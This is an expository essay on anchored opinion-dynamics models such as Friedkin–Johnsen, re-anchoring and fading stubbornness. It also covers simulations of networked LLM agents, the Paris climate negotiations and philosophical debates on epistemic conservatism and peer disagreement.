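In *Characterizing Opinion Evolution of Networked LLMs*, Probine, Bayiz and colleagues (2026) simulated networks of 30 agents, all running on the same model from the Llama, Qwen or Gemma family. The agents discussed climate change, vaccines or gun control. Each agent's prompt assigned it one of five opinions, from −1 for complete disagreement to 1 for complete agreement. Before each new post, an agent saw a few of its neighbours' posts and had to justify its position in light of those posts and its initial opinion. A separate program turned each post into a number by comparing it with one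 reference text in favour and one against.

The standard Friedkin–Johnsen model predicted the opinions no better than plain averaging did. Both failed because the agents drifted together toward one side, and anchors at the initial opinions only resist such a drift. Probine and colleagues therefore added a term that pulls every agent toward the same opinion b, whatever its initial opinion:

x(k+1) = λ_avg Wx(k) + λ_0 x(0) + λ_b b

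The three weights λ_avg, λ_0 and λ_b sum to 1. The new term cut the error in the predicted average opinion most for Llama, by 81–88%, and less for Qwen, by 56–66%. For Gemma on climate change, the error rose slightly because the simpler models already fitted well. The table shows the fitted weights for gun control, from a version of the model that also lets agents give more weight to others with similar opinions.

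| | Gemma 3 | Llama 3.1 | Qwen 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on own current opinion | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| Weight on neighbours | 0.16 | 0.004 | 0.05 |
| Weight on initial opinion | 0.002 | 0.04 | 0 |
| Weight on shared opinion b | 0.17 | 0.29 | 0.27 |
| Position of b | 0.40 | 0.85 | 0.64 |

The weight on the initial opinion never exceeded 0.04 for any model or topic, although the agents' instructions repeatedly stated that opinion. With the Llama weights and an average initial opinion of 0, two agents that start at −1 and 1 would settle at about 0.64 and 0.87. Less than an eighth of the original difference would remain, and the agent assigned to oppose the proposition would end up supporting it.

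In the terms used here, these agents are anchored to b, which is fixed and pulls on them in every round, rather than to their initial opinions. It is unclear what b represents. Probine and colleagues mention the models' training, the prompts and the way the program scores posts as possible sources, but don't separate them. The low weight on the initial opinion may be partly an artefact of the scoring. The program scored an agent's prompt until the agent had posted something, and a prompt and a post may score differently even if they express the same view.

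Akbar, Platnick and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Belief Layer for Controllable Opinion Dynamics in LLM Agents*, instead built the anchor into their agents. Each agent's belief is a probability stored outside the language model and updated by a formula. The language model only writes messages and judges how strongly the messages it receives support each side. In groups of 20 agents discussing an invented policy, with stubborn camps at the extremes and more open agents between them, the Friedkin–Johnsen equilibrium accounted for 93–99% of the variation in final beliefs. Because the anchor was built in, this mainly confirms that the mechanism still works when beliefs are turned into written messages and back into probabilities.

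The experiments also point to one possible source of a shared bias. When no agents were stubborn, they should have agreed near their initial average of 0.50. Agents running on one OpenAI model did, but those on a Claude model agreed on 0.15 and those on a Llama model on 0.01. Each model slightly distorted opinions in one direction as it wrote or read them, and these errors built up because the agents believed whatever they heard.

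The anchor in this system comes from selective forgetting. Each agent keeps its starting evidence permanently, while everything it hears later fades by 30% with each new message. When Akbar and colleagues switched off the fading, the evidence from others accumulated until it far outweighed the starting view, and the same camps came close to consensus. If people also remember their own first reasons better than other people's arguments, they could act as if anchored without being stubborn by temperament, and reminding them of the arguments they had heard would weaken the anchor.

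## Fixed anchors and anchors that move

Disagreement persists in the Friedkin–Johnsen model because the anchors never change. But a juror who is truly persuaded, or a voter who still holds a canvasser's view three months later, seems to have a new anchor. If everyone gets a new anchor each time a group discusses a question, even stubborn people usually end up agreeing.

### Starting from where the last discussion ended

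Re-anchoring means replacing the old anchor with the opinion reached at the end of a discussion. The concatenated Friedkin–Johnsen model repeats this indefinitely. Each discussion runs to its equilibrium, and its final opinions become the anchors for the next one. The first discussion turns the anchors u into Vu, the second turns those into V(Vu), and after r discussions the opinions are

V^r u

This is the French–DeGroot rule with a whole discussion in place of a round and V in place of W. People are stubborn within each discussion, but their original anchors don't carry over to the next.

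Tian and Wang assume that the stability condition holds and nobody is wholly stubborn. They prove that this then leads to consensus from any starting opinions if and only if at least one stubborn person's opinion reaches every other stubborn person, directly or through others. Opinions cannot cycle forever, because a stubborn person's anchor always keeps some weight in that person's final opinion. If the population contains two or more closed groups, it can end up in separate clusters instead.

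Wholly stubborn people are an exception because they finish each discussion where they started. Suppose the first and third people in the three-person example stay at 0 and 0.9, while the second starts at 0.3 with a stubbornness of 0.2. The second person ends the first discussion at 0.41 and the next at 0.44. Over further discussions, the second person approaches 0.45, which is halfway between the other two and doesn't depend on the second person's starting view.

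Tian and Wang justify re-anchoring with path dependence, the tendency of past decisions to constrain later ones. One of their examples is the width of American railway tracks, which derives from the wheel spacing of wagons by way of English tramways and railways. They assume that when a related issue comes up, people are as attached to their earlier opinions as they are to their anchors within a discussion. But people could easily be stubborn during one discussion and flexible by the next, or the reverse.

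### Where re-anchoring leads

The table shows results for the three people across several discussions. Their anchors start at 0, 0.3 and 0.9, and each person gives equal weight to everyone's current opinion.

| Discussions completed | Opinions, stubbornness 0.2 each | Spread | Opinions, stubbornness 0.1, 0.1 and 0.5 | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0, 0.30, 0.90 | 0.9 | 0, 0.30, 0.90 | 0.9 |
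| 1 | 0.320, 0.380, 0.500 | 0.18 | 0.617, 0.647, 0.793 | 0.176 |
| 2 | 0.384, 0.396, 0.420 | 0.036 | 0.734, 0.737, 0.770 | 0.036 |
| 3 | 0.397, 0.399, 0.404 | 0.0072 | 0.757, 0.758, 0.765 | 0.0075 |

When everyone is equally stubborn, each discussion reduces the disagreement to a fifth of what it was, and the group approaches its original average of 0.4. If some people are more stubborn than others, the group instead approaches about 0.764, much closer to the third person's starting view.

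To find this value in general, let y_i be the average that person i hears at the end of a discussion. The equilibrium equation, x_i = (1 − s_i)y_i + s_i u_i, rearranges to

[s_i / (1 − s_i)] (x_i − u_i) = y_i − x_i

Now multiply both sides by person i's network influence, π_i, and add up over the group. The right-hand side becomes zero, because averaging doesn't change the π-weighted average. What remains is

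Σ π_i [s_i / (1 − s_i)] x_i = Σ π_i [s_i / (1 − s_i)] u_i

So each discussion changes people's opinions but leaves this weighted sum of them unchanged. If the group eventually agrees, the shared opinion must therefore be an average of the starting views, each weighted in proportion to π_i s_i / (1 − s_i).

In the three-person example, everyone has the same network influence. The values of s_i / (1 − s_i) are 1/9, 1/9 and 1, which gives weights of 1/11, 1/11 and 9/11. The consensus is (0.3 + 9 × 0.9)/11, or about 0.764.

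After a single discussion, the third person's anchor has a weight of 5/7, or 71%, in the group's average. With re-anchoring, this rises to 82%. When the second discussion begins, the third person's original view already has a weight of about 64% in the first two people's new anchors, so those anchors also pull the average toward it. If the third person's stubbornness were 0.9, the weight with re-anchoring would be about 98%. Re-anchoring removes the disagreement but gives the most stubborn person in a fully mixed group more influence.

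If everyone is equally stubborn, the factor s_i / (1 − s_i) cancels, and the group reaches the French–DeGroot consensus. If Ana and Ben each had a stubbornness of 0.1, they would be about 11 percentage points apart after one discussion and 2 after the next, and would approach 56%, the consensus they would reach with no stubbornness.

Agreement reached this way is not necessarily more accurate. Suppose the three starting views are independent estimates of one fact, each with an error variance of 1. Their simple average has a variance of 1/3, but the consensus, which gives the third view a weight of 9/11, has a variance of about 0.69. *Wisdom of Crowds Effects under Antagonistic Interactions and Correlated Opinions* shows that the error is smallest when each person's weight is proportional to the precision of their estimate. A weight of 9/11 would therefore be ideal if the third person's estimate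 were nine times as precise as each of the others.

### When people re-anchor

So far, people have re-anchored only after a discussion has fully settled. If they re-anchor earlier, they still reach agreement, but on a different opinion. The table shows this for stubbornness values of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.5.

| Rounds before each re-anchoring | Weight of the third person's starting view | Eventual consensus |
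|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.47 | 0.51 |
| 2 | 0.57 | 0.58 |
| 5 | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| 10 | 0.79 | 0.74 |
| Until opinions settle | 0.82 | 0.76 |

Someone who re-anchors after every round is always attached to their current opinion, so their stubbornness works exactly like self-weight. In longer discussions, the third person can keep pulling the others toward the same anchor before moving it, and so gains more influence. Tian and Wang avoid this complication by assuming that people's new anchors are the opinions a completed discussion would have produced, even if the discussion stopped early.

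Re-anchoring also makes the effect of being completely open in a single discussion permanent. Suppose the third person has no stubbornness in the first discussion, while the other two each have a stubbornness of 0.2. All three then agree on 0.15, and the third person's initial opinion of 0.9 has no further influence, however stubborn that person becomes later. With fixed anchors, the initial opinion would regain its influence as soon as the third person became stubborn again.

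### The negotiations before the Paris Agreement

Bernardo, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Achieving consensus in multilateral international negotiations*, applied the concatenated model to the climate talks that led to the 2015 Paris Agreement. They collected attendance records for 295 United Nations meetings between 2001 and 2015. Fifteen of these were annual conferences open to all 196 parties (195 countries and the European Union), and the rest were held by 11 specialist bodies with 13 to 32 members each.

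In their model, each meeting is a Friedkin–Johnsen discussion that runs to equilibrium. Parties that attend take their final opinions to the next meeting, and absent parties keep the opinions they had. A party's stubbornness at a meeting is proportional to how often it spoke, up to a maximum of 0.95. Bernardo and colleagues could find out who spoke at only 63% of the meetings, so they chose the speakers at the rest at random. They also randomly made some silent parties stubborn. They had no data on how much weight the parties gave one another, so they used random weights in their main simulations.

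The annual conferences make agreement possible in the model. At each conference, the stubborn parties' opinions reach everyone, so no group of countries goes through the year's meetings uninfluenced by the rest. If there is no outside disturbance and no party is wholly stubborn, repeating this process every year guarantees eventual consensus.

Bernardo and colleagues shifted each party's opinion at random after every annual conference to represent outside events such as a change of government. The parties still came close to agreement within 15 simulated years in all 1,000 simulations, meaning roughly that the standard deviation of their opinions fell below a tenth of its initial value. This took longer when the parties were more stubborn on average. A party that never changed its opinion would eventually bring all the others to its position, but one such party shifted the outcome only slightly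 within the 15 years.

The model also estimates how much each party's starting opinion counts. The European Union had the most influence until about 2006, when other groups began to gain influence, including one formed by Brazil, South Africa, India and China. Bernardo and colleagues consider this broadly consistent with other accounts of the talks, and call it an indirect validation. They also tried equal weights and weights proportional to each country's economic output, and 29 parties were among the 40 most influential in all three versions.

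None of this shows that countries re-anchored. Bernardo and colleagues never measured a country's opinion, and an opinion in the model is an abstract number that doesn't correspond to any climate policy. The simulations reach agreement largely because Bernardo and colleagues assume that each meeting begins where the last one ended, which they call a drastic simplification. A model with fixed anchors would have left the parties' opinions divided, but parties with different opinions can still sign the same text.

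The random shifts are also a weaker test than they seem, because their size is proportional to the remaining disagreement and so shrinks as the parties converge. A real election can change a country's policy just as much when all the other countries agree. The influence of the starting opinions levels off around 2008–2010 because the modeled opinions have nearly converged by then, but the real negotiations failed in Copenhagen in 2009 and took another six years to succeed.

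The study is more useful as an argument about how to organise negotiations. If countries do carry their new positions from one meeting to the next, regular meetings of all the countries prevent separate groups from settling on different views.

### Stubbornness that fades

A group can also keep its original anchors and still reach agreement if people gradually stop defending them. *Friedkin-Johnsen Model With Diminishing Competition* (Ballotta, Vékássy and colleagues, 2024) studies a model in which everyone is equally stubborn in each round, but the level of stubbornness can change between rounds. If everyone can influence everyone else, averaging alone would not cycle, and the group does not already agree at the start, then it reaches the French–DeGroot consensus if and only if stubbornness shrinks to zero.

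This happens because the π-weighted average of opinions stays constant when everyone is equally stubborn. Averaging leaves it unchanged, and pulling everyone equally toward their anchors only mixes it with its own starting value. If the group ends in agreement, it must therefore agree on that starting value.

Agreement can be very slow when stubbornness fades. Suppose the three people's stubbornness is 1 in the first round, 1/2 in the second, 1/3 in the third and so on. After k rounds their opinions are 0.9/k apart, so it takes 100 rounds to remove 99% of the disagreement. Without stubbornness they would agree on 0.4 after one round. Ballotta and colleagues prove that with this pattern of fading, the remaining error generally shrinks in proportion to 1/k instead of exponentially.

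If stubbornness fades unequally, the group can agree on a different opinion. Ballotta and colleagues show that for any influence matrix of this kind and any initial disagreement, there is some unequal pattern that changes the result. In their construction, the person with the highest opinion refuses to move for a while and then becomes completely open, while everyone else is open throughout. If the third person in our example holds out at 0.9 for three rounds, the group agrees on about 0.75. If they hold out for ten rounds, the group agrees on 0.89.

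Even if everyone's stubbornness fades at the same pace, different initial levels matter. Suppose it is 0.1/k, 0.1/k and 0.5/k in round k. The group's average opinion, m, then changes in each round by

(0.7 / 3k) × (0.686 − m)

where 0.686 is the average the group would reach if stubbornness stayed at 0.1, 0.1 and 0.5. After 20 rounds, the three people are only about 0.01 apart, with an average of 0.57. But they continue to drift upward together, to 0.64 after 1,000 rounds, and approach 0.686. If stubbornness instead halves every round, the total pull of the anchors is limited, and the average stops at about 0.51. So stubbornness that eventually disappears can still have a lasting effect on what people agree about.

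Ballotta and colleagues study fading for engineering reasons. Machines that must agree on a value can hold on to their initial values until they have identified any malicious members of the network. Ballotta and colleagues say fading may be unrealistic for people, who don't simply forget their initial opinions. But the equations only require people to care less about defending those opinions over time, which might still happen.

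### Votes that harden or soften people

The results so far leave out how people react to losing. Ohlin, Bencherki and Tegling (2022), in *Achieving consensus in networks of increasingly stubborn voters*, add a vote after each discussion in the concatenated model. The outcome is the median of the final opinions, and a person at distance d from it starts the next discussion with a stubbornness of

s_i + c(1 − s_i)d

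where c sets the strength of the reaction. In their example, three people finish a discussion at 0.3, 0.1 and 0.9, with stubbornness of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.3. The median is 0.3. With c = 1, the first person's stubbornness stays at 0.8, the second's rises to 0.6 and the third's to 0.72.

Whether such a group reaches agreement depends on whether opinions converge faster than people become more stubborn. Ohlin and colleagues could prove consensus only in special cases that restrict the initial opinions and stubbornness. They also proved that if losing instead makes people less stubborn, a group in which everyone can influence everyone else always reaches consensus, and they demonstrated that it does so faster than with constant stubbornness. They chose a linear reaction partly because they knew of no evidence for a better one.

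Wang, Swartling Sennhed and colleagues (2026), in *Intransigence or compromise*, make the reaction all or nothing. Anyone whose opinion is further from the median than some threshold refuses to move in the next discussion, and everyone else compromises to some degree. They prove that opinions always settle if everyone can influence everyone else. Consensus is certain if the threshold is at least half the initial spread of opinions, but a lower threshold can prevent it. For example, if half the group starts at 0 and half at 1, the median is 0.5, and nobody ever moves if the threshold is below 0.5.

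A minority that refuses to compromise can gain a great deal of influence. Wang and colleagues consider five people who weigh all opinions equally, one starting at 1 and four at 0. When they compromise, their stubbornness is 0.1. Without votes, re-anchoring brings them to a consensus of 0.2. With votes, the lone dissenter is far from the initial median of 0 and so refuses to move in the first discussion, which pulls the other four up to 0.64. If the threshold is high enough for the dissenter to accept that result, all five then compromise and agree on their average, 5/7, or about 0.71.

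If some people on both sides remain intransigent, the people who compromise end up between them. The compromisers' final opinions depend on the intransigent people's positions and the network, not on their own starting views, as in the example with two wholly stubborn people.

### Loyalty to the start or to the present view

A stubbornness of 0.2 can describe someone who keeps returning to the view she began with, whatever she has concluded since, or someone who defends the view she holds now, including what she has learned from others. Both attitudes produce the same opinions in the model after a single discussion that starts from people's anchors.

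A second discussion can show whether people's anchors have moved. If the three people with a stubbornness of 0.2 discuss the same question again with their original anchors, they finish at 0.32, 0.38 and 0.50 again. If they have re-anchored, they finish at 0.384, 0.396 and 0.42. A person who has re-anchored also keeps the new opinion after leaving the group, instead of drifting back to the original one.

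People could also be loyal to both views. Suppose each new anchor gives a weight of a to the original anchor and 1 − a to the opinion just reached. The anchors for discussion r + 1 are then

u(r+1) = (1 − a)Vu(r) + a u(0)

This is the Friedkin–Johnsen rule, with each round a whole discussion, V as the influence matrix and a as everyone's stubbornness. Disagreement therefore persists for any a above zero, unless everyone with any influence started with the same view. With a = 0.1, the three people's opinions at the end of a discussion eventually settle about 0.02 apart, compared with 0.18 under fixed anchors. Complete agreement otherwise requires people to put no weight on their original opinions, though they can still be very stubborn about their current ones.

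## Epistemic conservatism and whether the model captures it

Epistemic conservatism is the view that already holding a belief gives a person some reason to keep it, although other reasons can defeat this one. The view defends the beliefs people hold now, so it does not readily justify a fixed anchor, which ties people to the opinions they began with.

### Three forms of conservatism

In the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doxastic Conservatism*, Hamid Vahid separates three claims that philosophers have defended under this name. The boldest is Roderick Chisholm's claim that anything we find ourselves believing has a presumption in its favour, unless our other beliefs explicitly contradict it. On his view, holding a belief therefore gives it some justification, though only of the lowest degree.

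Kevin McCain defends a similar view but specifies what defeats a belief. A person loses her justification for a belief if she has better reasons to think it false than to think it true. She also loses it if the reasons are equally good and the opposite belief fits at least as well with the rest of what she believes.

Gilbert Harman's version is a rule for changing beliefs, under which a person may go on fully accepting something as long as she has no special reason to stop. The fact that she already believes it doesn't have to count as support for it.

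Lawrence Sklar rejects Chisholm's claim as too strong. His own version applies only when the evidence supports rival beliefs equally. If a detective believes the butler did it and then notices that the evidence fits the gardener equally well, Sklar holds that she can go on believing it was the butler.

### Forgotten evidence and the cost of changing one's mind

Memory provides one of the best arguments for conservatism. Many people know that there were three Punic Wars but can't say how they learned it. McGrath (2007), in *Memory and epistemic conservatism*, observes that, memory aside, he has better evidence that it will rain later in the week than that there were three Punic Wars, because he has just seen the forecast. Yet it is rational for him to be more confident about the wars.

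One alternative explanation is that a remembered belief is rational if it was rational when the person formed it. In McGrath's counterexample, your six-year-old son told you that Hannibal fought in the third Punic War. You believed him despite having good reason to doubt him, and have since forgotten where the belief came from. The belief is false and you should never have formed it. But you now can't tell it apart from the rest of your historical knowledge, so it would be arbitrary to drop it and keep the rest. McGrath concludes that it is rational to keep it.

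Harman also argues that people's memories are too limited to keep track of their reasons for everything they believe, and that rechecking it all would take up their lives. Vahid objects that saving effort is a practical benefit, which doesn't make a belief more likely to be true. Abelard Podgorski uses the effort of rechecking to support a more modest view, that people needn't reopen a question until something makes it worth reopening, even if their present answer has little to support it. As Vahid points out, this view doesn't help someone who does have a reason to reopen the question but has forgotten the evidence.

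A common argument for Chisholm's version is that nobody can throw out all their beliefs and start again. We have to judge new claims using beliefs we already hold, including beliefs about which methods are reliable, so those beliefs must have some standing to begin with. Roger White replies that the same reasoning would justify dogmatism. If I trust my present view, I will expect changing it to lead me into error, so I should avoid anything that might change it.

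Sklar argues that people justify beliefs against a background of currently unquestioned beliefs. Several incompatible sets of beliefs could each be justified this way, and only a rule of keeping the beliefs one already has would settle which set to hold. Vahid replies that the background beliefs need justification too. If they are justified by fitting together, Sklar's rule is redundant, but if they are justified by being believed, Sklar needs the claim of Chisholm's that he rejects. The rule also seems wrong when the number of rival hypotheses grows. A detective who believes the butler is guilty should surely become less confident if the evidence fits not only the gardener but also the cook and the nephew.

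### Objections and replies

David Christensen imagines flipping a coin that lands out of sight and deciding to believe that it came up tails. Conservatism seems to justify this belief. Christensen contrasts it with his belief that India has more people than the United States, whose source he has forgotten. He thinks that belief is reasonable because of other things he knows, for example that he probably got it from a reliable source and that nobody has contradicted him, and that the mere fact that he believes it adds nothing. Vahid answers that neither is a real case of forgotten evidence, since Christensen never had any evidence about the coin and has forgotten only which source told him about India. That answer protects Harman's memory argument, but it doesn't make the belief about the coin any more reasonable.

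Richard Foley describes someone who holds a belief that nothing else she believes explicitly contradicts, although the opposite belief would be more reasonable in her circumstances. Vahid thinks the case needs more detail. If she has better reasons for the opposite belief, conservatism no longer supports keeping hers. If she has no reasons either way, calling the opposite more reasonable assumes that conservatism is false.

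Critics also object that conservatism could justify a badly inferred belief just because someone holds it. After five heads in a row, a gambler concludes that tails is due. He had no good reason to form this belief, but once he has it, conservatism seems to give him a reason to keep it. McGrath replies that the gambler remembers his reasoning and could find the mistake with a little ordinary thought. That is enough to defeat the belief, even though he hasn't noticed the mistake. By contrast, the logician Gottlob Frege was rational to accept an axiom that led to a contradiction, because finding the contradiction took Bertrand Russell's brilliance.

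A related worry is that forming a belief would give extra support to someone who already has good evidence for it. McGrath suggests that it may add no support, just as being told a fact you already know needn't make you more confident of it. If it does add support, he would limit conservatism to people who lack information about their past evidence, so that it would apply mostly to old memories.

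Christensen's other main complaint is that conservatism is partial to one's own beliefs. He imagines a device that compares your beliefs about fish with an expert's, finds a disagreement and replaces your belief with hers. He argues that you should switch it on, and that your own beliefs therefore have no special claim on you. McGrath replies that using the device is like asking the expert a question, which is sensible if you want to learn. Until you know what she thinks, you have no reason to give up any particular belief about fish. McGrath adds that beliefs deserve trust because beliefs in general tend to be well formed, not because they are one's own. This answers the charge of partiality but weakens the case for stubbornness, because a presumption in favour of everyone's beliefs is no reason to give your own extra weight once you know what other people think.

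Vahid objects that McCain's conditions for defeat leave very little role for the fact that a belief is already held. Whether the belief survives depends almost entirely on the evidence and the belief's fit with other beliefs.

### How the anchor compares

| | Which opinion it protects | Can reasons defeat it? | Does its weight respond to evidence? | Does it apply when nobody disagrees? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
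| Chisholm | Present | Yes, if other beliefs contradict it | It is a slight presumption that evidence can outweigh | Yes |
| McCain | Present | Yes, under either of his two conditions | It has no set weight and lapses on defeat | Yes |
| Harman | Present | Yes, given a special reason | It has no set weight and lapses on defeat | Yes |
| Sklar | Present | Yes, if a rival has better support | It counts only in a tie | Only if the person knows of a rival view |
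| Fixed anchor | Original | No | No | Yes, and it can break up an agreement |
| Re-anchoring | The one reached in the last discussion | No | No | Yes, but it leaves an agreement in place |

The last column shows how much a fixed anchor differs from all of the philosophical views. In the earlier example of five private estimates, everyone agreed on 40 after one round, and then their anchors moved their opinions apart again without any new evidence. Every form of conservatism would let them stay at 40, and so would re-anchoring at that point.

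Sklar's preference for the present view also disappears as soon as a rival has slightly more support, whereas an anchor pulls hardest on the people who have moved furthest from their initial opinions, even if they moved for excellent reasons.

Conservatism doesn't support returning to an original opinion, whether or not someone remembers the evidence for it. If she remembers the evidence, it can justify the anchor, as in the Gaussian example earlier, but then holding the belief adds no further justification. If she has forgotten it, she could appeal to conservatism, but that supports the opinion she holds now.

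### A belief from an unreliable source

Suppose the three people with anchors of 0, 0.3 and 0.9 have settled at 0.32, 0.38 and 0.50. The third person then learns that the source behind the 0.9 was unreliable. This removes the reason for believing 0.9 without showing that it is wrong. Philosophers call such a discovery an undercutting defeater, and McGrath's version of conservatism explicitly allows for it. Under McCain's and Harman's versions, the belief should also lose its justification if the person has no other support for it.

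With stubbornness fixed at 0.2, discrediting the third person's anchor has no effect. Their opinion stays at 0.50, and 0.42 of that comes from the discredited anchor. Only other people's opinions can move anyone in this model, so it cannot represent someone learning something about their own source. If the third person's stubbornness drops to 0, the group settles at 0.12, 0.18 and 0.15. The other two move as well because they had been relying indirectly on the same source. But we made that change from outside the model, and nothing in the update rule explains it.

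Re-anchoring is much closer to the instruction to keep what you now believe, but it handles this case badly in a different way. If the third person becomes completely open after the group has re-anchored, the next discussion ends near 0.35, far above the roughly 0.15 the group would have reached without the bad source. The other two people's new anchors still reflect the source's influence, and the model does not record where that influence came from.

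A conservative would accept this if the other two didn't know where their views came from. In another of McGrath's examples, you learn something about Florence Nightingale from a family friend, forget who told you, and later discover that the friend is unreliable. You can keep the belief, because you have no reason to connect it to him. But if the third person tells the others about the source, they have a reason to reconsider, and re-anchoring can't represent that.

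A re-anchoring person also drifts toward anyone who has weight in the influence matrix, while Harman's conservative doesn't change a belief without a special reason. As the previous section showed, repeated re-anchoring usually ends in agreement. Conservatism doesn't imply agreement, because it allows two people with different beliefs to keep them.

### Lehrer and Wagner's argument for consensus

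Keith Lehrer and the mathematician Carl Wagner argued in the opposite direction in their 1981 book *Rational Consensus in Science and Society*. They used French–DeGroot averaging to argue that people who respect one another's judgement are committed to agreeing. The argument goes roughly as follows:

1. Each person gives everyone in the group, including themselves, a weight that represents respect for that person's judgement on the question. The weights sum to 1.
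2. Someone who gives another person positive weight but doesn't move at all is acting as if that weight were zero. To be consistent, everyone must move to their weighted average.
3. If people still disagree after that, they still respect one another, so the same reasoning requires them to average again, and to keep doing so.
4. If respect connects the whole group, directly or through chains of people, repeated averaging leads to a single opinion.
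5. The members are therefore rationally committed to that opinion.

The fourth step is the theorem from the beginning, given the usual condition that rules out endless cycles. An anchored person satisfies the second step, since she gives others weight and revises her opinion in every round, but she also gives weight to her own original opinion. In Proskurnikov and Tempo's picture, that opinion is like an extra member who listens to nobody, which breaks the chain of respect that the fourth step needs. Lehrer and Wagner would have to show that the original opinion deserves no separate weight. Banerjee and Compte (2023), in *Consensus and Disagreement*, give a reason why it doesn't for an ideal Bayesian, whose current opinion already includes the initial one, so there is no reason to go back to it.

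The third step is harder to defend because it assumes that the weights can stay the same and that another round provides new information. French's example of three people in a line is a good test. Suppose their starting opinions are equally accurate, independent estimates, each with an error variance of 1. After the first round, the middle person holds the average of all three, with an error variance of 1/3, and can't do any better. Each end person holds the average of two estimates.

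In the second round, the end people should adopt the middle person's opinion completely, and the middle person should ignore both of theirs. The weights should change because of what each report now contains, not because anyone has lost respect for anyone. If the weights stay constant, the group converges to a consensus that weights the initial opinions by 2/7, 3/7 and 2/7. Its error variance is 17/49, or about 0.35, which leaves the middle person slightly less accurate than after one round. Banerjee and Compte make the general point that a Bayesian gives new reports less and less weight over time.

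Lehrer and Wagner had a richer version in which weights can differ between rounds. The later weights represent respect for people's ability to judge whom to respect, so later rounds pool opinions about reliability and needn't count the same estimates again. This helps, but it requires people to have informed views about who is good at judging who is good at judging, and most people have little evidence for such views after the first step or two.

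Constant weights are just as much of a problem for the Friedkin–Johnsen model. If Lehrer and Wagner's argument fails, that shows only that continued averaging isn't rationally required, not that people should keep returning to their initial opinions.

### Disagreement between peers

The second step has its own critics in the debate about peer disagreement. An epistemic peer is someone about as well informed and as good at reasoning about a question as you are. In a well-known example of Christensen's, two friends split a restaurant bill evenly and each work out the share in their head. One gets $43 and the other $45.

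Christensen and Adam Elga defend conciliatory views, according to which both friends should become much less confident. Elga thinks they should give each other's judgement the same weight as their own. Thomas Kelly has defended a more steadfast position. If the first friend did the sum correctly, her reasoning still supports $43, whatever mistake the other made. Kelly later gave more weight to the disagreement itself, but still held that the original evidence matters too. In answer to Lehrer and Wagner, his view suggests that you can respect someone's general ability and still have good reason to give their answer little weight on this occasion.

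To put this into the model, let each friend's opinion be their probability that the correct share is $43. Averaging the answers themselves would give $44, which neither friend has any reason to believe. Suppose the first friend starts at 0.9 and the second at 0.1. With equal weights and no anchors, both move to 0.5 and stay there until somebody checks the bill, much as Elga would recommend.

Now suppose each friend has a stubbornness of 0.5 and gives the other half of the weight to the other friend's current opinion. Both again move to 0.5 in the first round. In the second they move apart, to 0.7 and 0.3, and they eventually settle at about 0.63 and 0.37. A conciliatory philosopher would see no reason for them to separate again, since neither has redone the arithmetic. A steadfast one would want only the friend who did the sum correctly to hold firm, but the model treats both alike. So fixed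 stubbornness produces intermediate opinions, but it isn't a compromise between the conciliatory and steadfast views.

### When anchoring makes a group more accurate

People could still have a practical reason to keep returning to their initial opinions. In a long discussion, a person's initial opinion may be the only information they have that hasn't passed through anyone else. Banerjee and Compte make this argument in a model where people slightly mishear one another.

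Suppose two people both start at 50 and each consistently hears the other's opinion as 1 point higher than it is. If they only average, their opinions rise forever, because each passes the error back to the other. Anchoring to their initial opinions limits this buildup, so they settle at 59 with a stubbornness of 0.1 and at 54 with a stubbornness of 0.2.

Banerjee and Compte then let people choose their own stubbornness to make their final opinions as accurate as possible, given what everyone else chooses. Each person picks one level for many different questions. If people hear one another perfectly, everyone chooses no stubbornness and the group pools its information efficiently. Any lasting error in what they hear leads everyone to choose some stubbornness. The amount is surprisingly large because it shrinks only with the cube root of the error's variance, so making that variance a thousand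 times smaller reduces stubbornness only about tenfold.

The table applies their formulas to two people whose initial opinions have an error variance of 1. The errors in hearing have a variance of 0.01, so they are typically a tenth as large.

| Stubbornness of both people | Expected squared error of each final opinion |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | 2.31 |
| 0.10 | 0.91 |
| 0.23 | 0.57 |
| 0.35 | 0.54 |
| 0.50 | 0.56 |
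| 1 | 1.00 |

With a stubbornness of only 0.05, the two people would be more accurate if they didn't talk. If each chooses a stubbornness separately, both end up at about 0.23, but they would be more accurate if both chose about 0.35. Banerjee and Compte prove that people who choose separately always choose less stubbornness than would make the group most accurate. One reason is that each person ignores how their own openness adds to the errors that others hear.

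Too little stubbornness can also widen disagreement between groups. Banerjee and Compte consider two tightly connected clusters joined by a single link. When people are very open, the members of each cluster nearly agree with each other, but errors build up separately in each cluster and the two end up far apart.

This is a better argument for anchoring to the original opinion than any that conservatism offers, because it explains why people should protect their original opinion rather than their present one. But it depends on people using fixed weights. Someone who could track where each report came from wouldn't need the anchor. Uncertainty about other people's accuracy doesn't alone justify the anchor, since Banerjee and Compte show that plain averaging can handle that uncertainty if people who know more adjust more slowly.

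The initial opinions also have to contain separate information. If everyone has read the same newspaper, anchoring preserves many copies of the same mistake. *Wisdom of Crowds Effects under Antagonistic Interactions and Correlated Opinions* shows that when errors are correlated, the most accurate combination can require negative weights. Suppose two people's errors have variances of 1 and 4 and a correlation of 0.8. The best estimate gives the first person a weight of 4/3 and the second −1/3, because the second person's opinion is mainly useful for correcting the error they share. No version of the standard model can produce this estimate, since its weights are never negative.

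Who is stubborn also matters. Tian, Wang and Bullo (2022), in *How social influence affects the wisdom of crowds in influence networks*, compare the accuracy of a group's average opinion before and after discussion, assuming that initial opinions are independent and have no systematic bias. They prove that discussion can improve the average only if some members are more accurate than others. Discussion then helps if the more accurate members have more influence, but not too much more.

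The fully mixed group with stubbornness of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.5 shows both effects. The third person has 5/7 of the influence. Let the first two people's initial opinions each have an error variance of 1.

| Third person's error variance | Error variance of the average before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.24 | 0.14 |
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.55 |
| 5 | 0.78 | 2.59 |

In the first row, influence is proportional to precision, as in the ideal case from the previous section. But discussion makes the average worse unless the third person is at least 2.2 times as precise as the others.

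A group's average can also stay the same while its members become more accurate. If all three members start out equally accurate and each has a stubbornness of 0.2, the error variance of the average remains 1/3. Each person's error variance falls from 1 to 0.36, close to the 0.33 they would reach without anchoring to their initial opinions.

Some evidence suggests that stubborn people do tend to know more. Tian and colleagues describe experiments with the Delphi method, a structured way of collecting experts' opinions over several rounds. People who kept their initial estimates were more accurate than those who changed them, and in some studies more accurate than the whole group. Perhaps people keep their estimates when they have good arguments for them. But then their stubbornness would be a response to reasons, which a fixed s_i does not capture.

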